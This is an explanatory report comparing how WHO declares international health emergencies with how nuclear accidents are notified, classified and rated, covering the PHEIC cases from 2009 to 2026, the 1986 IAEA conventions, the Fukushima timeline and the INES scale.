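|---|---|---|---|
| H1N1 influenza | April 2009 | 25 April 2009 | August 2010 |
| Polio | No single report | 5 May 2014 | Still in force |
| Ebola, West Africa | March 2014 | 8 August 2014 | March 2016 |
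| Zika and linked birth defects | October 2015 (birth defects) | 1 February 2016 | November 2016 |
| Ebola, eastern Congo | August 2018 | 17 July 2019 | June 2020 |
| COVID-19 | 31 December 2019 (WHO found Wuhan's announcement) | 30 January 2020 | May 2023 |
| Mpox, worldwide | May 2022 | 23 July 2022 | May 2023 |
| Mpox, mainly Central Africa | No single report | 14 August 2024 | September 2025 |
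| Ebola (Bundibugyo virus) | 5 May 2026 | 17 May 2026 | Still in force |

The process can move quickly. In 2009 the first Emergency Committee met by teleconference within 48 hours of the decision to convene it, according to *World Health Organization Perspective on Implementation of International Health Regulations*. But the wait between the first report of an outbreak and the declaration of an emergency has ranged from twelve days to more than eleven months. A long wait is not always a mistake, since many outbreaks start small and some never become emergencies. *Public Health Emergency of International Concern (PHEIC) has Declared Twice in 2014* cites predictions from 2012 and 2013 that the coronavirus disease MERS might qualify as an emergency, but it did not.

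The West African Ebola epidemic is the clearest case of a declaration that came too late. Guinea reported the outbreak in March 2014. By late June, Médecins Sans Frontières, the medical charity treating many of the patients, was calling it out of control. Emails the Associated Press published in 2015 show that senior WHO officials had discussed a declaration that June but feared it would anger the affected countries and damage their economies. The committee did not meet until August, when it readily agreed that a declaration was needed. By then, countries had reported about 1,700 cases and more than 900 deaths. The epidemic eventually infected more than 28,600 people and killed over 11,000, according to Daily Sabah's *DRC's Ebola crisis deepens as WHO maintains international emergency*.

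In January 2020, division within the emergency committee delayed the declaration of an emergency. The committee had 15 members, according to *WHO International Health Regulations Emergency Committee for the COVID-19 outbreak* (Jee, 2020), which one of them wrote. They met on 22 and 23 January and split almost evenly. Several thought it was too early to declare an emergency when the only options were yes or no, and the Director-General did not declare one. The members met again a week later and agreed that the outbreak was an emergency. The delay was short compared with the others in the table, but a week was a long time to wait for more evidence while confirmed cases rose about thirteenfold, from fewer than 600 to more than 7,800.

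In July 2022 Tedros became the first Director-General to declare an emergency without the committee's support. The emergency was over mpox, a viral disease related to smallpox. Since May it had been spreading in dozens of countries where it had been rare or absent, mostly among men who have sex with men. The committee advised against a declaration in June. When it met again in July, nine members were against and six in favour, by Tedros's account. Opponents pointed to the small number of deaths and the risk of stigma, while supporters pointed to rapid spread in new places and to how little anyone knew about the disease. By the time Tedros declared the emergency, 75 countries and territories had reported more than 16,000 cases.

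He was entitled to do so because the committee only advises. It is less clear whether its members were arguing about the legal criteria. In a 2020 analysis for *BMJ Global Health*, Mullen and colleagues checked 66 committee statements on nine events against the three elements of the legal definition. Committees often did not explain which elements an event met, and they interpreted the same elements inconsistently. Mullen and colleagues recommended standard guidance and an explicit justification for each element.

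The second Ebola emergency in the table illustrates the problem. In June 2019 the disease spread from the Congo into Uganda, and the committee still advised against a declaration. Its acting chair said there was little to gain from one and potentially a lot to lose. The legal definition of an emergency does not include that test. The Director-General must weigh the risk of interference with international traffic, so the fear of border closures was relevant to whether a declaration would be wise, but not to whether an emergency existed. When a committee combines the two questions, outsiders cannot tell which one it has answered.

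### One alarm or several?

A PHEIC has no levels, and very different events share the status. Polio has had it for more than twelve years. Daily Pakistan's *Pakistan faces WHO's Fresh Travel Restrictions over Polio Threat* (2026) reported that the committee had unanimously recommended extending it for another three months from 21 August, with four wild polio cases so far that year in Pakistan and Afghanistan. The Ebola epidemic has the same status, with 11,613 confirmed cases and 5,678 deaths by 17 November, according to WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026). There are sound reasons for both declarations, in polio's case because the world is close to eradicating the disease and could lose that chance. But a health minister in a third country cannot judge from the label alone how worried to be.

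In 2009, WHO's plan for pandemic influenza had six phases, which depended on where a virus was spreading. Phase 5 required sustained community outbreaks in at least two countries of one WHO region, and phase 6 required them in another region as well. Neither definition included a number of deaths or any other measure of severity. WHO moved to phase 6, the top of the scale, on 11 June 2009. That day its Director-General, Margaret Chan, said she expected the pandemic to be of moderate severity.

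Because the phases were numbered upwards, much of the public took the highest one to mean the worst kind of disease. Some governments had also signed vaccine contracts that took effect when a pandemic was declared, so the declaration triggered spending. When most cases turned out to be mild, critics in the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly accused WHO of exaggerating the danger. An independent committee chaired by Harvey Fineberg, an American physician, reviewed the episode and reported in 2011 that it had found no evidence that commercial interests had influenced WHO's decisions. It did criticise the complexity of the phases and the lack of a consistent measure of severity. WHO simplified the phases in 2013 and told countries to base their actions on their own risk assessments.

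The phases accurately described geographical spread, but it was a mistake to treat the phase number as a measure of severity too. A virus can spread everywhere and do modest harm, or stay in one province and kill half its patients. Anyone designing a severity scale therefore has to choose what it measures, and to expect the public to read the top level as "worst" whatever the criteria.

Reformers have mostly asked for just one extra level, below the PHEIC. An independent panel that reviewed WHO's handling of Ebola suggested this in 2015, and the divided COVID-19 committee made a similar request in January 2020. Like a confidential notification, a lower-level alert would need less evidence and could come sooner. It would also have given the COVID-19 committee an option its members could agree on.

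However, a new level would add another boundary to argue over. Governments might treat anything below the top level as permission to wait, and nervous trading partners could close their borders just as readily at the lower level. An extra level is also useful only if it triggers some action, such as releasing funds or starting daily reports. Otherwise it is just an announcement, and WHO can already issue warnings about outbreaks that are not emergencies.

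The negotiators of the 2024 amendments considered an "early action alert" below the PHEIC but left it out. Instead, they added the pandemic emergency above the PHEIC, which makes the PHEIC the second-highest level of alert, as Health Policy Watch's *Ebola outbreak is a deadly regional threat* points out. The reform therefore gives WHO a higher alert for a disaster already well advanced, while the delays in 2014 and 2020 came at the lower end of the scale.

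WHO already grades its warnings outside the legal categories. When it issued its first recommendations for Ebola in May 2026, it rated the risk as very high for the Congo, high for Uganda and neighbouring countries, and low for everyone else. Unlike a single global level, these ratings can vary by place. They also carry no legal consequences, so officials can revise them quickly. They are probably the better way to inform people, but they do not release money or override a reluctant government.

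### Did governments act differently?

The evidence on whether declarations bring help is weak, because nobody can rerun an epidemic without one. Large-scale help reached West Africa after the Ebola declaration of August 2014. In September the United States announced a military mission of about 3,000 troops, and the UN set up an emergency mission. But in late July an infected traveller had arrived in Lagos, Nigeria's largest city, and news had come out that American aid workers were infected. Fear of the disease abroad may have contributed as much to the response as the declaration's legal status.

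COVID-19 is more discouraging. WHO's declaration of an emergency in the last week of January 2020 gave governments time to prepare, but many did not use it. According to Jee, the declaration was partly meant to prompt countries with weak health systems to prepare, and WHO published a response plan four days later. The independent panel that later reviewed the pandemic, led by former heads of government Helen Clark and Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, called February 2020 a lost month because so many countries waited to see what would happen. When governments did act, their measures differed widely, and WHO could not enforce a common plan. Chatham House contrasts Sweden's voluntary measures with China's strict controls and New Zealand's attempt to eliminate the virus, and describes the global response as improvised.

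The 2026 Ebola epidemic allows a rough comparison, because one declaration covered both Uganda and the Congo. Uganda had only a handful of imported cases at the time. Its government postponed the annual Martyrs' Day celebrations, which can attract up to two million people, and WHO thanked it. By late August the Emergency Committee had praised Uganda for controlling the disease, with no new cases since 16 July, according to WHO's report on the committee's second meeting. The Congo started with a much larger outbreak in a war zone. In November it was still finding 400 to 500 new infections a week, and the epidemic had grown about twice as fast as the West African one did in its first six months, Daily Sabah reported.

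This declaration came twelve days after the first alert, sooner than either of the other two for Ebola, but it could not supply what the Congo lacked. No vaccine or treatment was approved for the Bundibugyo virus. By 20 May, WHO had approved $3.9 million from its contingency fund, a small sum for an epidemic on this scale. Armed groups and mistrust kept health teams out of some areas. Daily Sabah wrote in November that some medical staff had reportedly gone unpaid since August, which had led to strikes. Of the 720 deaths in the three weeks before WHO's November update, 452 happened outside treatment centres.

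## When must a country report a nuclear accident, and who passes the warning on?

The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident is the nuclear counterpart of the International Health Regulations. Government experts met in Vienna on 21 July 1986 and had drafts of it and a second treaty ready by 15 August. The IAEA's General Conference, the assembly of its member states, adopted both at a special session on 26 September, five months after the Chernobyl explosion. The notification convention took effect on 27 October, after Czechoslovakia, Denmark and Norway had agreed to be bound by it.

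The experts could start from the guidelines on reporting accidents across borders that the IAEA had published in January 1985. Those guidelines were voluntary and had been available for fifteen months when the Soviet government kept silent.

### Which accidents count

The treaty's English text, which appears in the United Nations Treaty Series as *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986), fills only six pages. A state must notify others of an accident that meets three conditions:

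- it involves one of the facilities or activities on a list;
- it has released radioactive material, or is likely to;
- the release has crossed a border, or may do so, and "could be of radiological safety significance for another State".

The list includes "any nuclear reactor wherever located", which covers reactors on submarines and icebreakers. It also includes fuel factories, waste stores and the transport of fuel and waste, as well as radioactive materials used in hospitals, farms, factories and laboratories or to power spacecraft.

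The list of accidents that states must report leaves out nuclear weapons. Article 3 lets states voluntarily report accidents outside the list, but it doesn't mention weapons or any other specific kind. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China declared in 1986 that they would also report accidents involving nuclear weapons and weapons tests. This promise has some value, but a government that had just lost control of a warhead would have strong reasons not to report it.

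The third condition is the hardest to apply. The convention gives no dose or quantity at which a release becomes significant, and no flowchart like Annex 2 of the health rules. The state where the accident happened judges for itself. At Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, about half of a reactor core melted in March 1979, but little radioactivity escaped, and the nearest border was several hundred kilometres away. With hindsight, nobody abroad needed a warning. For a few days, though, engineers feared that a bubble of hydrogen in the reactor vessel might explode, and honest officials could have disagreed about whether a release across the border "may result".

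If a state wrongly decides that the trigger is not met, other states can do little. The nuclear convention has no procedure like WHO's requests for verification. Under Article 6, a state that is already providing information must answer requests for more, as far as is reasonably practicable, so on a literal reading a government that has reported nothing has no duty to answer. A dispute can go to arbitration or the International Court of Justice if negotiation does not settle it within a year, but states may opt out of this procedure, as China, India and others have done.

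The European Community adopted a less subjective trigger in December 1987. Under its rules, a member state that decides on widespread measures to protect its own public in a radiological emergency must notify the European Commission and the member states likely to be affected. Officials can argue at length about whether a release is significant for another country, but they can hardly deny having told their own citizens to stay indoors. However, a government can avoid the duty by taking no protective measures. The Soviet government took none for the public in the first day after Chernobyl, and people in the neighbouring town of Pripyat spent that Saturday as usual.

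### What the warning must contain

Once the trigger is met, the state must "forthwith" notify the IAEA and every state that the accident has physically affected or may affect. This is stricter than the health rules in one way, because it allows no 48-hour period for assessment. But without a fixed deadline in hours, it is harder to prove that a state reported too late.

The first message needs to include only the nature of the accident, its time and, where appropriate, its exact location. The state must then "promptly" provide more detail, including the facility involved, the assumed or established cause, how the accident will probably develop, and the make-up, quantity and height of the release. It must also supply current and forecast weather and water conditions, radiation measurements, the protective measures it has taken or planned, and the predicted behaviour of the release over time.

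After Chernobyl, Swedish scientists had to work out most of this for themselves. The drafters asked only for data "as then available", so not yet knowing the cause does not justify withholding a first report. The government must then update the information at suitable intervals until the emergency is over.

A state may send its detailed information in confidence, and others must respect that confidence. The IAEA immediately forwards the first notification to its member states, the parties to the convention, other states at risk and relevant international organisations. It supplies the later details on request.

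### From the plant to Vienna and out again

The company that runs a reactor reports to its own government and has no obligations to the IAEA under the treaty. The government reports to other governments, so each state must name a point of contact that is available at all times, as well as *competent authorities*, the bodies responsible for the subject.

In practice, the contact is usually called a *national warning point*. HERCA (2024), an association of European radiation protection authorities, lists Austria's as the situation centre of the interior ministry, while the competent authority was the radiation protection division of the climate ministry. The two divide the work much as a health focal point and the new health authorities do. Austria has no nuclear power plants, but it is downwind of other countries' reactors and so has more reason than most to want several sources of warning.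 It has bilateral agreements on the subject with ten countries, including Russia and Ukraine.

The IAEA receives accident reports at its Incident and Emergency Centre in Vienna. According to the IAEA's *From Preparedness to Resilience*, the centre opened in 2005, works around the clock and has 29 permanent experts, with more than 200 other staff on standby. It moves to full operation when a report meets set criteria, such as the declaration of an emergency at a power plant. Governments send it messages through a secure website, the Unified System for Information Exchange in Incidents and Emergencies (USIE), which has over 1,500 users in 173 member states and 21 international organisations.

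A magnitude 7.6 earthquake hit Japan's Ishikawa prefecture at 4:10 p.m. on 1 January 2024, a public holiday. Just over an hour later, the system alerted the centre's emergency manager that six nuclear power plants might be affected. Japan found no abnormalities and had sent an update by midday in Vienna, which reached other countries within seconds. Reporting was not compulsory, because there was no release or sign of one. The IAEA still encourages governments to report such events if they might worry the public, and messages that take so little effort easily pass the warning rule.

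Governments also need someone to interpret the information. The centre has a tool that compares radiation readings with levels set in advance and uses colour to show where people should shelter or leave. Another tool turns data on a reactor's condition into simple diagrams. The World Meteorological Organization predicts where the plume will drift, and WHO can help find specialist doctors. A committee of these and other organisations, with the IAEA as its secretariat, maintains a joint plan that sets out who does what, so they don't have to divide the work during the emergency. The plan gives none of them authority over the others.

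The IAEA tests these arrangements with three kinds of exercise. The simplest, ConvEx-1, checks whether contact points answer an alert within a set time at any hour, and whether their registered details are still correct. ConvEx-2 tests whether officials can exchange information and arrange assistance. ConvEx-3 simulates a severe emergency from start to finish. The 2013 ConvEx-3 exercise simulated a radiological emergency in Morocco. Martincic, who led its evaluation, lists earlier ones at power plants in Romania in 2005 and Mexico in 2008.

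The most recent large exercise, in June 2025, again simulated an accident at the Romanian plant at Cernavodă and lasted 36 hours. More than 75 countries and ten organisations took part, according to the IAEA's *Global Nuclear Emergency Exercise Concludes, Testing International Response in Simulated Reactor Accident* (2025). More than twice as many countries have users on the secure website. The countries that take part are presumably better prepared, and they know the date in advance. The simple test of who answers the telephone may therefore reveal more about the system's weak points than the large exercise does.

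### Help on request

The second treaty of 1986, the *Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident*, covers requests for help after the warning. A state can ask any other party, the IAEA or other international organisations for help, wherever the accident began. It must specify what it needs as far as it can. A state that receives a request must promptly say whether it can help and on what terms, but it may refuse.

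The IAEA passes requests for help to countries that may have the right people or equipment, and coordinates the help internationally if the requesting state wants it to. It also keeps a register, RANET, of what countries can offer. Austria, for instance, has registered teams that survey radiation and recover lost radioactive sources. Such help is also useful when no reactor is involved. In 2024 the IAEA helped after someone found a radioactive source in a storm drain at Liberia's largest hospital.

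Much of the treaty settles questions that could hold up a rescue team at an airport:

- **Who is in charge?** The requesting state directs the operation on its territory, while the visiting team keeps its own leader for day-to-day supervision.
- **Who pays?** The helper may offer its services free. Otherwise the requesting state reimburses it, though the helper can waive or postpone the bill and must consider the needs of developing countries.
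- **Who is liable?** The requesting state may not sue the helpers for damage they cause there, must handle claims that others bring against them, and compensates them for deaths, injuries and lost equipment. Wilful misconduct is an exception.
- **What about customs and courts?** Visiting staff whom the requesting state has accepted get immunity from arrest and legal process for their work. Their equipment enters free of duty, and the host must ensure its return.

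A state can opt out of the treaty's main provisions on immunity and liability when it joins, which leaves those questions to be negotiated during an emergency. The treaty also provides help only on request, so a government that is too proud to ask, or too slow to realise that it should, receives none.

### Declaring an emergency before anything leaks

The notification trigger depends on a forecast about radiation in another country, but the people in a reactor control room need a trigger they can read off an instrument. The IAEA's safety standards therefore use *emergency classes*, and each class starts actions that planners worked out beforehand.

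| Class | What it means at a power plant | What begins |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | Protection has weakened, or its state is uncertain | Staff assess and repair; responders get ready |
| Facility emergency | People on the site are in danger, but the public is not | Protective action on the site |
| Site area emergency | Protection has weakened severely, and further failures could endanger the public | Protective action on the site; preparations nearby |
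| General emergency | A release that endangers the public has happened or is a substantial risk | Protective action on and off the site |

Not every emergency can escalate to a higher class. A dropped container of spent fuel, for example, might endanger workers but never threaten anyone outside the site, so it would be a facility emergency that could not become a general one.

Operators choose the class by comparing the plant's condition with a list of *emergency action levels*, thresholds agreed in advance. One example is the loss of electricity. A reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down, and most plants need electric pumps to remove that heat over the long term. If the pumps stop, the water boils away, the fuel overheats, and within hours it may start to melt. Radiation monitors outside the plant may show nothing unusual until it is too late to move people calmly.

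Operators of American plants typically declare a site area emergency if the plant loses all alternating-current power, from the grid and from its own generators, for 15 minutes. They declare a general emergency if they are unlikely to restore that power within the time the plant can cope without it, often about four hours. Under US rules, operators should declare the emergency within 15 minutes of the readings that call for it, and tell state and local authorities within another 15. A general emergency also brings a recommendation on protecting the public, commonly to evacuate everyone within about three kilometres and people further downwind.

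Engineers estimated the probability of a meltdown and the dose in the next county years earlier, so the control room crew only has to measure voltage and time. This method depends on engineers understanding how a reactor fails. Such a list would be much harder to write for a technology if nobody had worked out how it could fail.

### Fukushima, March 2011

Japan had its own condition-based triggers when a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi plant. Its law set one threshold for reporting an unusual event to the government and a higher one for a nuclear emergency.

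| Japan time | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 March, 2.46 p.m. | An earthquake cuts the plant off from the grid |
| 3.37 p.m. | The main tsunami wave arrives and floods the generators |
| 3.42 p.m. | The operator, TEPCO, reports a loss of all alternating-current power |
| 4.45 p.m. | TEPCO reports that emergency cooling of two reactors may have failed |
| 7.03 p.m. | The prime minister declares a nuclear emergency |
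| 9.23 p.m. | The government orders evacuation within 3 km and shelter within 10 km |
| 12 March, 5.44 a.m. | It extends the evacuation to 10 km |
| 3.36 p.m. | Hydrogen explodes at Unit 1 |
| 6.25 p.m. | The government extends the evacuation to 20 km |

The triggers themselves worked well. The flood had also knocked out many of the instruments, so TEPCO's staff could not tell how much water covered the fuel or whether more was going in. They treated the missing information as a cooling failure and reported it within about an hour of the wave. For Unit 1, they withdrew the report when a gauge briefly started working again, then resubmitted it soon after.

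The government was slower, taking more than two hours to declare an emergency and over four and a half to order the evacuation. By the time it gave that order, according to later analyses, the fuel in Unit 1 had begun to melt. But the order still came 18 hours before the explosion. If officials had waited for high readings outside the plant, they would have lost most of that time.

Acting early also did harm. More than 50 hospital patients and nursing home residents died during the evacuation or soon after it, many of them for lack of care on the way. A trigger for evacuation before a release needs to come with a plan for people who cannot safely be moved quickly, and the plans around Fukushima were poor.

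Japan told the IAEA on the day of the accident that it had declared an emergency and was evacuating people near the plant, and the IAEA passed this on to other countries. Later information was less satisfactory. Within days the IAEA's Director General, Yukiya Amano, was publicly asking Tokyo for more timely detail, and he flew there to press the point. On 16 March the United States advised its citizens to stay 80 kilometres away from the plant, four times the radius of Japan's evacuation zone. Governments were free to draw different conclusions from the data that the convention required Japan to supply.

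Japan's neighbours complained most sharply about the water that TEPCO began pumping into the Pacific on 4 April. TEPCO planned to release more than 10,000 tonnes of mildly radioactive water to free up storage for much more dangerous water. Japanese officials mentioned the plan to foreign diplomats at a briefing that afternoon and sent written notice at about the time the pumping started. South Korea, the nearest neighbour, protested that nobody had consulted it, and its prime minister called the Japanese authorities incompetent. Japan maintained that the discharge would do no significant harm across borders, in which case the convention did not oblige it to tell anyone. But in its report to the IAEA that June, the Japanese government conceded that it had not informed its neighbours adequately.

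Both positions are understandable, and they show that the legal trigger has little to do with what neighbours want to know. This release was planned, so Japan could have warned them days earlier with almost no effort. Even the accident as a whole was a less certain case than one might expect, because the wind carried most of the radioactive material out over the ocean and other countries received only traces. In the first days, a release that mattered for their safety was plainly possible, which is enough for the duty to apply, but with hindsight one could argue that no such release happened.

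During the Fukushima accident, the IAEA did little more than pass on what Japan confirmed. In September 2011 its member states gave it the added job of analysing the information it receives in an emergency and explaining how the accident might develop. It still depends largely on the affected country for data from inside the plant.

It is hard to say exactly how often states have formally invoked the notification convention, because they send their messages over a confidential system. The number must be very small. Apart from Fukushima, few accidents since 1986 could have met the trigger, and no government reported a release when a cloud of ruthenium drifted over Europe in 2017. Most messages sent through the IAEA in Vienna are presumably voluntary, like Japan's on New Year's Day 2024. They give the contact points practice for the rare occasions when reporting is compulsory.

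## How does the nuclear event scale give an accident a number?

The notification convention obliges governments to send one another measurements, but these mean little to most of the people downwind, as Sweden found in 1986. In 1990 the IAEA and the nuclear agency of the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, brought experts together to design something simpler, the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES). It gives an event involving radiation a single number from 0 to 7, much as a magnitude does for an earthquake. France and Japan already had similar scales. The IAEA's *INES The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale User's Manual* (2009) sets out the rules in about 200 pages.

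The designers wanted each level to be roughly ten times as severe as the one below. Officially, Levels 1 to 3 are "incidents" and Levels 4 to 7 are "accidents".

| Level | Name | Release into the air, in terabecquerels (TBq) of iodine-131 or the equivalent | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | Major accident | More than about 50,000 | Chernobyl, 1986; Fukushima, 2011 |
| 6 | Serious accident | About 5,000 to 50,000 | Kyshtym, Soviet Union, 1957 |
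| 5 | Accident with wider consequences | About 500 to 5,000 | Windscale, Britain, 1957 |
| 4 | Accident with local consequences | Tens to about 500 | A single death from radiation |
| 3 | Serious incident | None set | A worker with severe radiation burns |
| 2 | Incident | None set | A worker over the annual dose limit |
| 1 | Anomaly | None set | A member of the public over the annual dose limit |
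| 0 | Below scale | None set | A fault with no safety significance |

INES covers civilian accidents and excludes military events, deliberate attacks, the effects of treatment on patients, and ordinary industrial injuries, so a worker's fatal fall at a reactor is not rated. The IAEA is not entirely strict about the military exclusion. The manual's worked examples include lightly altered versions of the accidents at Windscale and Kyshtym, which both made plutonium for weapons.

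### Harm, barriers and safety layers

Officials give each event three grades, one for harm to people and the environment, one for loss of barriers and control inside the facility, and one for weakened *defence in depth*, the overlapping safety layers that should stop one failure from becoming an accident. The highest grade is the event's rating.

For smaller events, the scale measures harm by the dose people received. An event is Level 2 or higher if one member of the public gets more than 10 millisieverts, about four years of natural background radiation. A radiation burn means at least Level 3, and a death means at least Level 4. The number of victims can then raise the level. If the doses were too low to cause direct injury, ten people add one level and a hundred add two. If people were injured or killed, more than three victims add one level and more than thirty add two.

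One of the IAEA's examples closely follows an accident in Goiânia, Brazil, in 1987. Two people took a radiotherapy source from a half-demolished clinic, thinking it might have scrap value, and broke it open. The caesium inside glowed blue, so friends and relatives came to look, and several families took grains of it home. Four people died. Those deaths made the accident Level 5 (a single death would have made it Level 4), even though the amount of caesium released was only about a hundredth of what Level 4 requires.

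Officials rate large releases by the amount of radioactive material that escaped instead of the dose people received. A well-run evacuation keeps doses low, so a rating based on doses would make a severe accident look mild.

The grade for barriers and control applies only to large facilities and fills a gap between the other two. If a reactor core melts but the building around it holds, hardly anyone outside is harmed, and without this grade the accident could get at most a 3. The IAEA therefore puts an accident at Level 5 once more than a few per cent of a power reactor's fuel has melted. The grade goes no higher than 5, however much of the core melts. Three Mile Island got its 5 under this grade, although the highest dose that anyone outside the plant could have received was 0.8 millisieverts, too little to count on the scale.

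Officials grade defence in depth by asking how bad the accident could have been if every safeguard had failed, and how many independent safeguards were left. They can add a level if one cause disabled several safeguards at once, or if procedures or the plant's safety culture were poor. The grade exists because the vast majority of nuclear events harm nobody, and without it they would all be rated 0, whether trivial or nearly catastrophic.

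The scale can also rate a near miss. In 2006 a solution of highly enriched uranium leaked onto the floor of a fuel plant in Tennessee. If enough of it had collected in one place, it could have started a chain reaction and given anyone nearby a potentially fatal dose of radiation. No chain reaction occurred, but the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) still reported the event to the IAEA as Level 2, and the plant closed for seven months, according to *Meltdown or Mishap?* (Biello, 2008). The public heard about it only the following year, because the NRC had been withholding documents about the plant.

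A near miss is rated Level 3 at most, and only at a facility where an accident could have reached Level 5 or above. This limit is defensible afterwards, since the accident didn't happen, but during an emergency it means that a reactor with one safeguard left rates no higher than an event in which fifteen people each received 20 millisieverts.

### The arithmetic of a release

A becquerel is one radioactive decay per second, and a terabecquerel (TBq) is a trillion of them. Substances differ enormously in the harm they do per becquerel, so officials convert each one into the amount of iodine-131 that would give people the same dose. The choice of iodine is "somewhat arbitrary", the IAEA admits, but it is usually one of the more significant substances in a reactor accident. Some of the multipliers are:

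- noble gases such as xenon: effectively 0, because they neither settle on the ground nor stay in the body;
- tritium: 0.02;
- iodine-131: 1;
- caesium-134: 3;
- strontium-90: 20;
- caesium-137: 40;
- plutonium-239: 10,000.

If *A* is the amount of a substance released, in TBq, and *f* is its multiplier, the total release *R* is

*R* = *A*₁*f*₁ + *A*₂*f*₂ + *A*₃*f*₃ + …

Officials compare *R* with boundaries at about 500, 5,000 and 50,000 TBq. The fire at Windscale released 500 to 700 TBq of iodine-131 and 20 to 40 TBq of caesium-137, so its estimated *R* ranges from 500 + (20 × 40) = 1,300 TBq to 700 + (40 × 40) = 2,300 TBq. This range is between the first two boundaries, so the fire was a Level 5 accident. The boundaries are deliberately approximate because early estimates of a release are also approximate.

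Japan's nuclear regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), was part of the economy ministry, METI. On 12 April 2011, NISA published its calculations for Fukushima in a METI document on the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES), *INES Rating on the Events* (2011). The document presented them alongside an estimate by a separate advisory body, the Nuclear Safety Commission, and figures for Chernobyl.

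| | Iodine-131 (TBq) | Caesium-137 (TBq) | Caesium × 40 | Total *R* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fukushima, regulator | 130,000 | 6,100 | 244,000 | 374,000 |
| Fukushima, commission | 150,000 | 12,000 | 480,000 | 630,000 |
| Chernobyl | 1,800,000 | 85,000 | 3,400,000 | 5,200,000 |

By the regulator's figures, caesium made up less than 5% of the becquerels but 65% of *R*. The two estimates for Fukushima differ by a factor of 1.7, but both put the accident at Level 7. The regulator would have had to overestimate the release more than sevenfold for the accident to belong at Level 6.

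### From 4 to 7 in a month

The regulator first gave Fukushima a provisional Level 4 rating on 12 March, the day of the explosion at Unit 1. The geophysicist David Smythe (2011) records this rating in his *Appendix* on individual accidents, though some accounts begin with the Level 5 rating. The regulator moved to Level 5 on 18 March, rating Units 1, 2 and 3 separately. It based these ratings on damage to the reactor cores, for which 5 is the maximum, so it needed an estimate of how much radioactive material had escaped before it could go higher.

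That took until 12 April. Analysts estimated the release from what had probably happened inside the reactors, and the Nuclear Safety Commission estimated it from radiation readings outside. The regulator then replaced the three 5s with a single 7 for all three units, as NucNet's *Fukushima Daiichi INES rating increased to level 7* reported. At least one reactor would have reached Level 7 on its own, because if three reactors released 374,000 TBq between them, at least one must have released at least a third of it, which is more than twice the boundary for Level 7.

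The Fukushima-Daiichi accident's rating rose from 5 to 7 even though nothing had got worse at the plant. The Atomic Energy Society of Japan's *Comments on INES level 7 tentative estimation for Fukushima-Daiichi Accident* (2011) made this point at once, since the society expected many people to misunderstand the news. Radiation around the plant was gradually falling, but anyone who saw the new rating could reasonably have thought that the accident had just become a hundred times worse.

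### Informing and triggering

The evacuation did not depend on the accident's rating. The government had extended the evacuation zone to 20 kilometres a month before it announced the level 7 rating. On 11 April, the day before that announcement, it said it would set up further evacuation areas beyond 20 kilometres, according to the IAEA.

The scale's designers intended this separation. Countries use INES voluntarily and rate events on their own territory. The IAEA's *International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES)* states that the scale is neither a notification system nor a trigger for emergency action. The manual encourages countries to share any event at Level 2 or above, or of international interest, within 24 hours if possible, but the rating creates no treaty duty. In the United States, according to the NRC's *International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale*, the NRC sends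 the IAEA its ratings of Level 2 and above but does not require plants to use INES when they classify an emergency or alert local authorities.

For those decisions, operators use emergency classes, which take into account what could still happen. INES rates what has already happened, so a provisional rating will probably not reflect a large release that is possible but has not occurred. On the afternoon of 11 March 2011, when Fukushima Daiichi had lost its alternating-current power and nothing had leaked, the INES rating could have been 3 at most. Under the American rules, operators would have declared a site area emergency that afternoon. A government that waited for a high INES rating before moving people would act only after the radiation had reached them.

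Officials also must not use the response to set the rating. In another of the IAEA's examples, the police evacuate everyone within two kilometres of a damaged power station, which then releases about 42 TBq of iodine equivalent. The accident is rated 4 with or without the evacuation. If evacuating people raised the rating, a cautious government would look worse than a reckless one and might hesitate to act.

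There is a similar reason not to attach duties or money to the number. A country that rates its own accident already has some motive to choose a low number, and legal or financial consequences would strengthen that motive.

### Objections to INES

Level 7 has no upper limit, so Chernobyl and Fukushima share it. Fukushima released about 7% as much radioactive material as Chernobyl by the Japanese regulator's estimate, and about 12% by the commission's. The regulator's announcement gave the figure as about 10%, directly after the new rating. The comparison was fair, but a scale that needs such a correction has failed to show how severe an accident was, at least for the worst accidents.

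If the scale continued above Level 7 in the same steps, Level 8 would begin at 500,000 TBq and Level 9 at 5 million. Chernobyl would be a 9, and Fukushima would be a 7 on the regulator's estimate or an 8 on the commission's. One argument for stopping at Level 7 is that releases this large call for much the same long-term measures, though people living nearby might still want to know whether a release was a 7 or a 9.

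Another objection is that ratings come late and others may dispute them. France's nuclear safety authority publicly put Fukushima at Level 6 on 15 March, three days before Japan moved to 5. Greenpeace (2011), which opposes nuclear power, applied the manual's multipliers in an assessment dated 25 March and reached 7, eighteen days before the regulator did. Japan had lost many of its instruments, and a provisional rating that officials revise is better than none, but outsiders with less access to the plant were closer to the final rating.

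One complaint about the scale is that countries rate their own accidents. In the same episode, critics had a reason to distrust a low rating because NISA belonged to a ministry that promoted nuclear power. The IAEA cannot impose a different rating. But the country concerned usually has the best data, and because the method is public, anyone with an estimate of the release can redo the calculation. Officials in other countries can also see a non-public form showing how a government reached its rating. These checks work well for a large release that instruments abroad can detect, but poorly for a near miss, where the only evidence is inside the plant.

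The IAEA has kept the scale's seven levels and responded mostly with advice on communication. In 2018, representatives of 51 countries reviewed a draft of a new manual that drew on Fukushima and added a chapter on explaining ratings to the public, according to the IAEA (2018).

### Smythe's magnitude scale

David Smythe (2011), in *An objective nuclear accident magnitude scale for quantification of severe and catastrophic events*, proposed a more radical change. Seismologists use magnitude for the size of an earthquake and a separate scale, intensity, for how hard it shakes a particular place. He argues that INES mixes up the two, and that it is a public relations tool with no objective basis. His alternative measures only the size of the release:

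*M* = log₁₀(20*R*)

Here *R* is the release into the air, measured as in INES in TBq of iodine-131 equivalent. The factor of 20 aligns the two scales, so that 500 TBq, the top of INES Level 4, gives log₁₀(10,000) = 4.0. Each tenfold increase in the release adds one to the result, with no upper limit.

For Fukushima, the regulator's April estimate gives 20 × 374,000 = 7.48 million, which has a logarithm of 6.9. For Chernobyl, 20 × 5.2 million = 104 million, which has a logarithm of 8.0. Anyone used to earthquake magnitudes would notice the difference of 1.1, which corresponds to a release about fourteen times as large.

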